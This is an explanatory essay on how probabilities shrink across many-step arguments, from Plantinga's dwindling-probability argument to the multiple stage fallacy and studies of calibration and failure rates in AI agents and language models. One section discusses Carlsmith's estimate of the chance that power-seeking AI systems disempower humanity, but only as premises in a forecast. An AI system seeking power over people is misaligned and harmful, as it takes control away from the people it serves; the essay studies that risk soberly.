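In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the product rule to criticize attempts to establish Christian doctrine from historical evidence, including the work of the philosopher Richard Swinburne. Such an argument must first show that God probably exists, given everything people know apart from theism, then that God would probably want to reveal something, that Jesus probably rose from the dead, that this probably amounted to God's approval of his teaching, and so on. Each claim is only probable given the ones before it, so the probability that all of them are true shrinks with each step. If six claims each had a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the probability of all six would be about 0.26. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne agrees that the argument has to begin with the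 existence of God on background knowledge, but disagrees that the shrinking probability defeats it.

The multiplication is sound. *In Defense of Dwindling Probability*, a Secular Frontier blog post that sides with Plantinga, presents his argument as an ordinary use of the rule for multiplying probabilities. The dispute is about which probabilities to multiply.

The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied that Plantinga had misread the structure of the historical argument. He treated the probability of God's existence on background knowledge alone as an upper limit on the probability of everything that followed. But evidence that a miracle happened is also evidence that God exists, so it raises the first probability in the product as well as the later ones.

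An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that God's existence has a probability of 0.50 given the background knowledge, and that a certain miracle has a probability of 0.02 if God exists and 0 if he does not. People then report the miracle, and their reports are a thousand times more probable if it happened than if it did not.

| | Before the reports | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
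| God exists | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The miracle happened, if God exists | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The product rule holds in both columns, and the final 0.91 is far above the supposed ceiling of 0.50. Multiplying the old 0.50 by the new 0.95 gives 0.48, which is wrong because only the 0.95 reflects the reports.

This reply removes the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the historical argument succeeds. If the reports were only ten times more probable given the miracle than without it, the final figure would be 0.09. The strength of the reports depends on the witnesses and the history, and the limits on what an unreliable witness can establish apply here too.

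McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, makes a related objection to Thomas Crisp, who tried to revive something like Plantinga's principle. She argues that Crisp judges an argument without looking at its specific evidence, and that it would be absurd for people to treat their acquaintances this way. The chance that a woman called Ilse exists, lives in Bergen and keeps bees is tiny before one has any evidence, but a visitor who has spent an afternoon in her garden can be almost sure of all three.

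A low product can also mislead even when its figures are correct. The product is the chain confidence, and the conclusion may be true even if the chain fails. The table assumes that each step has a confidence of 0.98 and that a failed chain leaves the conclusion as probable as it was beforehand.

| Steps | Chain confidence | Conclusion, if 0.10 likely beforehand | Conclusion, if 0.70 likely beforehand |
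|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

An argument with 200 steps almost certainly fails at at least one of them, but the conclusion in the last column is still more likely true than false. This does little to help someone defending a specific doctrine that was improbable to begin with.

### What a careful reasoner must accept

Suppose a woman has worked out a long code number in 100 deductive steps from a premise she is sure of. She makes an error about once in a hundred steps, and she has no other evidence about the number. Although she has in fact made no mistake, her chain confidence is 0.37, and so is the probability of her conclusion, as with the stranger's bank code.

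If she follows Hume's regress to the end, she should have no opinion about the number, or about anything else. If she thinks only in degrees of confidence, she should be 37 percent sure of the conclusion and act accordingly, with no further question of whether she believes it.

If she counts confidence above 0.9 as belief, she may believe the result of step 10, which has a probability of 0.904, but not the result of step 11, at 0.895. She then has to say that she believes the tenth result and sees that the eleventh follows from it, but does not believe the eleventh. Schechter's argument has a similar consequence, though he sets no numerical threshold. Lasonen-Aarnio's revised principle would also stop the woman once the total risk was too high for knowledge.

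Under Williamson's closure principle, someone who competently deduces a number from something she knows also knows that number. She must then accept that, on her evidence, she probably doesn't know it. Someone who made a mistake at step 60 could feel the same, and neither of them can use the principle to tell which of the two they are.

If a reasoner loses her entitlement between steps, as Sue does, she should write everything down and keep the earlier steps in view. Good notes would then preserve most of her confidence. On Schechter's account, notes would help her find mistakes, but she would still have to allow for the chance that she slipped while making each step.

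Unless she accepts the full regress, she can raise her confidence by checking, but she has to decide when to stop. Schechter thinks people should check as much as is reasonable given their time and abilities, since too much checking may introduce more errors than it removes. Two people with the same evidence may therefore have different duties to doubt it. Schoenfield (2022) is less hopeful. She argues that reasoning aimed only at truth can't settle when to give in to doubt, and that those who say self-doubt should sometimes make people abandon a belief can't explain why it shouldn't make them doubt everything.

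## When does multiplying the steps give the wrong answer?

The woman who worked out the code number knew she made about one mistake in a hundred steps. People who forecast an election or judge a business plan rarely know their error rate, so they have to guess how confident to be in each step. The product rule is exact, but it gives a wrong answer when the guesses are wrong, and a small error repeated at every step compounds as the chain gets longer.

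In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, describes a common way that multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer. A forecaster splits an event into stages, gives each a cautious probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost any event look improbable this way.

### Why the product comes out too small

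Yudkowsky thinks the main cause of the error is that forecasters don't condition each stage on the ones before it. They estimate the probability of a late stage from what they know at the start, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already succeeded.

Suppose one in ten outsiders who enter an election is a strong campaigner, who gets through each stage of the contest with probability 0.9. The others get through each stage with probability 0.4, and nobody can tell beforehand which kind a candidate is. Every success makes it likelier that the candidate is strong, so the chance of getting through the next stage rises:

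| Stage | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The six chances in the right-hand column multiply to 0.057. A forecaster who uses the opening figure of 0.45 for every stage gets 0.008, which is about seven times too low. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

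Forecasters also leave out other routes to the same outcome. The baker's illness was a route outside the villager's chain, but an outcome can also happen without one of the chain's stages. Suppose a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning a majority of delegates before the party convention and, if not, an even chance of winning a fight at the convention. The chance of the nomination is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A forecaster who treats the convention fight as a stage every candidate must pass gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

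The remaining cause is that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 1, so they write 0.8 where 0.98 belongs. For a single stage the difference seems modest. But if a forecaster gives about 0.8 to any stage at all, the number of stages decides the answer:

| Stages | Result at 0.8 each | Result at 0.98 each | Step confidence that gives a result of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
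| 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

An event has the same probability however finely a forecaster divides it. As the last column shows, someone who divides an event with an even chance into more stages must give each stage a higher probability. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set these probabilities too low, because a figure like 0.97 looks reckless to them. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a motive to list more stages.

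### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran FiveThirtyEight. In an August 2015 article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, lists the six stages Trump had to get through: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the gathering of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6 percent.

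By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky estimates that the bettors put his chances in those two stages at roughly 90 and 80 percent.

Trump's victory does not show that 2 percent was too low, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence of a mistake, because it concerns what Silver should have expected once Trump had done well. If Silver had kept 50 percent for each of the first four stages and used 74 percent for the last two together, his forecast would have been 4.6 percent. Poor conditioning on the last two stages would therefore explain roughly a threefold error. This estimate is rough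 because by March the bettors had also seen months of polls.

Silver instead blamed the lack of a formal statistical model, according to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. He and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and gave them too little data. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's view that his starting estimate should have been 10 to 12 percent. An 11 percent starting estimate, with a combined 74 percent for the last two stages, would have required about 62 percent for each of the first four. On his own later view, Silver was somewhat too pessimistic about the early stages and much too pessimistic about the late ones.

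Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also forecasts elections, puts more weight on what Silver did afterwards. In *Did data journalism lose*, he argues that FiveThirtyEight committed itself to the six-stage theory, although it was possible to see Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. In early January, Silver still gave him a 12 or 13 percent chance. Both criticisms can be right, since a forecaster who starts with bad conditional probabilities can still revise those for the remaining stages as each one passes.

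Arbital adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never happened. In his original post, Yudkowsky thought missing routes were not critical to Silver's error.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) used the same method more carefully. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split the event into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

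Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their combined figures from May 2023:

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
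| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
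| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith regards his product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for those cases. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

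He had anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. He warned that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that because they are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, each extra premise lowers the result. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent.

Nate Soares, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report and a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this check was not enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of about one half, so an argument with n premises will come out at about 1 in 2^n. That is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares worries that Carlsmith's figures come mostly from this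 habit.

The two versions of Carlsmith's argument partly test this. If the habit alone had produced his answer, cutting the premises from six to three should have made it eight times larger, but it stayed at about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he says he tried to make the versions agree.

Soares's own figures changed more. He put the three premises at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gives 77 percent. He then made off-the-cuff estimates for the six premises and got 69 percent, so even a critic who was looking out for the fallacy got a lower answer with more stages. Soares thinks both figures are too low.

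Soares also objects that Carlsmith multiplied only the steps leading to catastrophe. A forecaster could instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive until 2070. Soares gives an example with at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 percent) and a competent research culture (60 percent), which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He doesn't endorse those numbers, but uses them to show that the answer can depend on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three, so the forecaster must also estimate how likely it is that all three are necessary. Skipping that estimate would repeat the missing-routes error and make survival look too unlikely.

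Carlsmith and Soares agree that some claims really do need many separate things to be true. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For other claims, he suggests finding whatever links the premises and making it a premise of its own. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked about that directly. In the invented election, this takes one line:

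P(nomination) = 0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.4^6 = 0.057

This gives the same answer as multiplying the six rising step confidences, but the forecaster doesn't have to guess how much each success should change the next estimate.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 percent was about five times the product of their figures for the premises. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six figures that multiply to 44 percent but put the overall probability at 65 percent. Both gaps fit the theory that multiplying gives answers that are too low, but they have other possible explanations. Kokotajlo's overall figure may include catastrophes outside the six premises. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of each person's own product. Nobody can check these estimates against the outcome yet, so we don't know which figures are more accurate.

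### What people lose by not multiplying

People who judge the probability of a whole event directly often overestimate it, as in Bar-Hillel's bets and the conjunction fallacy. Plans with many steps usually look too safe for the same reason. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he says he never multiplies the steps and advises others not to.

Carlsmith similarly defends his method by arguing that someone who compresses an argument into very few premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, can overlook how many things the conclusion depends on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also thought overconfidence in simple, poorly tested models was a much bigger problem than the one Yudkowsky described.

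The same person can overestimate a plan's chance of success when judging it as a whole and underestimate it when multiplying the steps. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, so its true chance is 0.70. A manager judging the plan as a whole may anchor on the single steps and feel 0.9 sure of it. If the manager instead gives every step a cautious 0.8 and multiplies, the answer is 0.21. The first estimate would lead an investor to put in too much money, and the second to turn down a good plan.

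Splitting an event into steps also helps people find out what they disagree about. The superforecasters' overall probability is a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they expect the dangerous technology more strongly than he does. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, against his 21 percent. But they think people are far more likely to keep control of the technology, so their figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, against his 25 percent. Carlsmith says the last premise is largely a question of ethics, so he gives the superforecasters' view of it less weight than he would a factual forecast.

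### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Experimenters have compared splitting a question into parts with answering it directly, using questions with known answers, and splitting has helped only sometimes. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) describes a 1975 experiment in which Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked people to estimate quantities such as the pounds of tobacco processed in the United States in a year. Some people answered directly, and others were told how to break the problem into smaller ones. Breaking it down helped, especially when people knew almost nothing about the subject.

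Splitting a judgement into steps helped less when people already knew the subject. In a 1973 study, Gettys, Michel and Steiger asked people to reason through several stages about students' heights, scores, sex and subjects of study. People's direct judgements were almost as accurate as the answers the researchers calculated with probability theory. The calculated answers were clearly more accurate only in a second experiment, which used urns.

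Burns and Pearl asked 107 engineering undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether their mothers had blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students estimated the answers and were paid more for being more accurate. For example, some estimated directly how many of the undergraduates with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes themselves. Others gave three related estimates, from which the researchers calculated this figure. Overall, the calculated figures were about as accurate as the direct ones, and they were better in five of the nine comparisons where the two clearly differed.

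This experiment also gives some support to the idea that people avoid extreme probabilities. In 65 percent of cases, the true share was closer to 0 or 1 than the graduate students' average estimate. The tendency was slight, and averaging may explain some of it, because guesses about a very small share can be too high by more than they can be too low. The questions linked only two facts at a time, so the results may not hold for long chains.

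Engineers face a related problem when they draw a fault tree, a diagram that groups the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel supply and the ignition, and another for all other causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects. But people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches.

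When a fault tree leaves out some branches, people should add the probability of those branches to "all other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that people add only part of it. They tested several explanations and found that a broad one was availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A planner who works from a short list of dangers will therefore feel too safe.

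The results probably apply to forecasts made in stages too, although the experiments did not test this. Someone who reads about a single route to an event will tend to underestimate the probability of the routes the writer left out. A sceptic who presents one obstacle as two may make it seem larger, even if each probability looks fair.

Forecasters who do well often split questions into stages. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This is one person's memory, but it fits newer results from AI systems. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems now do about as well as superforecasters on a running test of forecasting accuracy. The leading system, from the company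 Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries. The sub-questions may help mainly by leading the system to relevant information, so its performance doesn't show that multiplied probabilities are accurate.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews contests between automated forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Among the winners in autumn 2025, the practice most strongly correlated with success (0.48) was capping forecasts so that none came too close to 0 or 1. This also appears to favour caution, but it makes more sense to cap the final forecast than to cap every stage. A forecaster who never goes above 0.95 for a stage can't give a twenty-stage event a probability above 0.36, however likely it is.

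### How to multiply without falling into the trap

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a disused railway line to her town will reopen within five years. The council must approve the plan, the government must pay for it and the builders must finish on time. As of today, she gives these stages probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.12.

She should write down a direct estimate before multiplying, so that the product doesn't anchor it. Past cases are a good source if she can find them. If four of ten similar lines reopened within five years, she might start from 0.40.

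She then re-estimates the chance of each later stage, imagining she has just read in the newspaper that the earlier ones succeeded. Council approval would mean the plan has strong local support, so she raises the chance of government money to 0.6. With approval and money in place, the project would look well run, so she raises the chance of finishing on time to 0.7. The product is now 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25.

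Next she adds the other routes. If the public plan fails, a private company might still reopen the line. She gives that a 5 percent chance, which brings the total to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.29. People tend to forget routes that nobody has listed, so she should ask a neighbour or a railway enthusiast to suggest some before settling on 5 percent.

The result is still below her direct estimate of 0.40. She should look for the reason instead of choosing the number she prefers. The ten other lines may have been in richer towns, which would make 0.40 too high. If she can't find a difference like that, she should suspect that her estimate for one of the stages is still too low.

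Changing the number of stages can show her which one. If she merges the council's approval and the government's money into a single question, she might say 0.45, although her separate figures multiply to 0.36. If she splits the building work into buying land, laying track and passing a safety inspection, she might give each part 0.8, which multiply to about 0.51, although she gave the whole job 0.7. The three parts must average about 0.89 to multiply to 0.7. She can then ask whether laying track is as doubtful as 0.8, or whether 0.7 was too high for the whole job.

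She might settle on 0.42 for approval and money together, and keep 0.7 for the building work. With the private company added, the answer is 0.33. If her different ways of dividing the question still give very different answers, she should report the range.

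## Do language models notice doubt building up as they reason?

A language model also works through a hard question in stages, writing each one down. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Models do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning before answering, and companies now train "reasoning models" to do so at length. Each written step becomes part of the input to the next, so a wrong number in step three usually makes step four wrong too.

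A language model could show doubt by stating a lower percentage, spreading its probability over more tokens, or giving different answers when run again. How much doubt it should show depends on how fast its errors accumulate.

### A half-life for AI agents

The objection that Miranda examined assumes that a model makes errors at a constant rate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tested a similar assumption on whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* His data came from METR, an organisation that gives software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks to AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

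Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If H is the 50% horizon, then

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/H)

Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, as the product rule does for two equally risky halves. The prediction is the same whether someone treats an hour's work as one step or six, so the formula avoids Silver's mistake. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this close enough, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

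Human success rates did not fit the formula. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so under the formula they should have succeeded on 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also warned that the human data pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

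In a reanalysis of METR's data, Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change during a task by adding a shape parameter, κ:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/H)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. The table shows what the shape does to a reasoner whose 50% horizon is one hour:

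| Shape κ | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steady failure rate) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He added that METR's curve, which uses a different formula, fits slightly better than Hamilton's. The two curves are close for tasks of medium difficulty, but the 99% horizon is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on Hamilton's. The data therefore provide little evidence about how long an agent can work at the reliability most jobs require.

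### Why the curve cannot settle it

The failure rate in the curve can fall even if no agent gets safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 60 percent chance. The average success rate is 0.65 for one-hour tasks, 0.49 for two-hour tasks and 0.40 for three-hour tasks. The failure rate per extra hour seems to fall from 35 percent to 25 and then 18, although it is constant within each task. The same arithmetic applied in the invented election, where each success made it more likely that the candidate was strong.

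Tasks vary in how reliably a model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the length at which GPT-5 is predicted to succeed half the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

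In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curve can't show whether failure rates rise within tasks if its slope, β, is at most 1. A mixture of tasks with steady failure rates can then produce exactly the same curve as tasks whose failure rates rise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as (1/4)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon, so β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Of the ten frontier models that Zhao analysed in METR's current set of tasks, only one had an estimated β above 1.

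Running an agent several times on the same task can show whether the risk of failure rises over time. If each task has a steady failure rate, succeeding twice at one hour is as likely as succeeding once at two hours. In the invented mixture, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.4²) = 0.485, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. If two one-hour successes are more common than one two-hour success, the second hour must be riskier than the first.

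When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no version of the main analysis showed a falling failure rate, and for nine of the ten frontier models the analysis pointed to a rising one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten showed a clear rise. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the data are weakest for the longest tasks, where the question matters most.

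### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

The repeated-run test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with a task in which every step has a known answer. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. The same problem can stop after 24 steps or continue to 48.

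Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, 100 problems, running each one eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Three more experiments on new problems gave the same result. In one of them, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

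The failure rate also rose within a run. On the 48-step version, the model got everything right about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if the failure rate from its first 24 steps had held steady. When Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct number, the failure rate returned to that of a short task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the same decline in accuracy per step, even when researchers gave models the full plan and all the knowledge they needed. The decline came partly from models making more mistakes when the text already contained their own earlier ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

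On these simple tasks, errors more than compound because each added step also makes the other steps more likely to fail. A model that detected this would lower its confidence in the whole chain faster than its confidence in the early steps would suggest. It is still unclear whether errors in real software work behave the same way.

### Asking for confidence after every step

Theron tested whether models lower their chain confidence at all. He used four models with publicly available weights (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4). Each model tried 400 or 550 math problems eight times, for a total of 15,200 attempts. The problems were school word problems and competition questions of medium difficulty. After every step, the model had to write down its step confidence and chain confidence.

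Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15 to 85 percent of its attempts, so that an error was neither inevitable nor a fluke. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. It was given the correct answer but not the confidence figures. On 100 flawed solutions whose errors people had already located, it picked the exact step 85 times and came within one step 94 times. Theron also checked 30 of the new solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on 28.

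This left 2,017 solutions with a known first error and 1,821 without any. The table shows what the models wrote at the moment they first went wrong. The last column gives the discrimination (AUROC) of chain confidence, comparing only steps with the same number:

| Model | Step confidence at first error | Chain confidence at first error | Average chain confidence in error-free solutions | First errors where chain confidence fell by 10 points or more | Discrimination |
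|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 |

Llama's chain confidence came closest to tracking doubt as it built up. It fell by at least 10 points at 8.7 percent of first errors, compared with 4.1 percent of matching steps in error-free solutions. The difference is real, but a supervisor who relied on these drops would miss more than nine in ten first errors.

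Comparing steps with the same step number matters because a solution is more likely to have gone wrong by its eighth step than by its second. Theron counted every step after the first error as off track, so someone who only counted steps, ignoring the mathematics, would score between 0.69 and 0.74. Every model's chain confidence scored lower, between 0.50 and 0.60, before Theron removed the effect of step number.

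About 47 percent of these solutions contained no error, so a well-calibrated model's chain confidence should have ended near 47 percent on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' failing, because Theron chose problems that they often got wrong, and they could not know that. But the choice of problems does not explain why their confidence was almost the same in flawed and sound solutions to the same problems.

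Theron also tested what he called the confidence ratchet, the idea that a model whose confidence drops at a wrong step soon reasons its way back to certainty. He found only 117 drops in confidence, which gave him little to test, and they showed no sign of the effect.

### The limits the numbers should have obeyed

The two percentages cannot vary freely. By the product rule, five steps at 95 percent should have given a chain confidence of 77 percent.

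But Theron asked for confidence in each step "taken on its own", which could also mean a probability that ignores the earlier steps. The right confidence in the whole chain of five steps would then be between 75 percent, if no two steps ever fail together, and 95 percent, if all five always fail together.

In all four models, chain confidence at the first error was within half a point of step confidence. The models appear to have repeated their step confidence as their chain confidence. A person who treated each accepted step as settled would do the same, because their only remaining doubt would be about the latest step.

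Qwen's chain confidence was on average 9.2 points above the product of its step confidences. For the other three models the excess was between 0.6 and 1.7 points, but their step confidences were so close to 100 percent that there was almost no doubt to combine, so the smaller excess does not mean that they combined it better. Even ten steps at 99.9 percent multiply to 99 percent. A controller that did the multiplication for the model would lower Qwen's figure and leave Phi-4's nearly unchanged. Phi-4 would have to give useful step confidences before multiplying them could produce a useful chain confidence.

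### Inserting the doubt by hand

A model that does not produce doubt might still respond to it. To test this, Theron cut off solutions just after the text of the wrong step, inserted new confidence figures, and let the model continue from there eight times. Both figures were 95 percent in one version and 10 percent in another. The format was identical, so any difference between the versions had to come from the numbers. He then did the same to correct steps in error-free solutions to see how much harm a false alarm does.

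| Model | Errors corrected after "95%" | Errors corrected after "10%" | Sound solutions still right after "95%" | Sound solutions still right after "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Low figures raised the share of errors corrected by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but also lowered the share of sound solutions that ended correctly by 3.5 to 18.1 points. The figures contained no information about what had gone wrong, so they worked by making the model look again. A sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error worked better, raising the share of errors corrected to between 13 and 43 percent.

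In a second set of runs, the model was instructed to re-examine its earlier steps whenever chain confidence was below 50 percent. This made the 10 percent tag about as effective as the sentence in every model except Mistral. For Llama, it also raised the loss from a false alarm to 22.8 points, the largest in the study. With the tag, Llama's continuations showed signs of backtracking almost as often after a sound step (91.7 percent) as after a wrong one (92.3 percent).

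### How accurate a warning has to be

Inserted doubt is worth having only if it lands on wrong steps often enough. Let p be the precision of the warnings, meaning the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Let G be the gain from flagging a wrong step and C the cost of flagging a sound one, both in percentage points. The average change in accuracy per warning is

p × G − (1 − p) × C

The net gain is positive when the precision p is greater than C / (G + C). For Llama without the extra instruction, G is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 and C is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / 23.2, or 56 percent. If 70 of every 100 warnings are right, Llama gains 70 × 0.102 ≈ 7.1 correct answers and loses 30 × 0.13 = 3.9. If only 40 are right, it gains 4.1 and loses 7.8.

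| Model | Break-even precision, ordinary instructions | Break-even precision, told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 21% |

Phi-4's 21 percent is the least certain of these figures. Phi-4 solved most of the problems too reliably for them to be included, so the estimate is based on only 25 flawed solutions and 18 sound ones. The measured harm from a false alarm could also be due to chance.

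The thresholds may also be somewhat too low. Theron measured the gain against solutions into which he had written 95 percent, but in practice the alternative to a warning is to leave the model's own figures alone. When he did that, Llama corrected 13.4 percent of its errors, so the 10 percent tag gained only 7.4 points over doing nothing. If a false alarm still loses 13 points, Llama's break-even precision rises to 64 percent. Theron did not run sound solutions with their original figures, so the loss from a false alarm compared with doing nothing is unknown.

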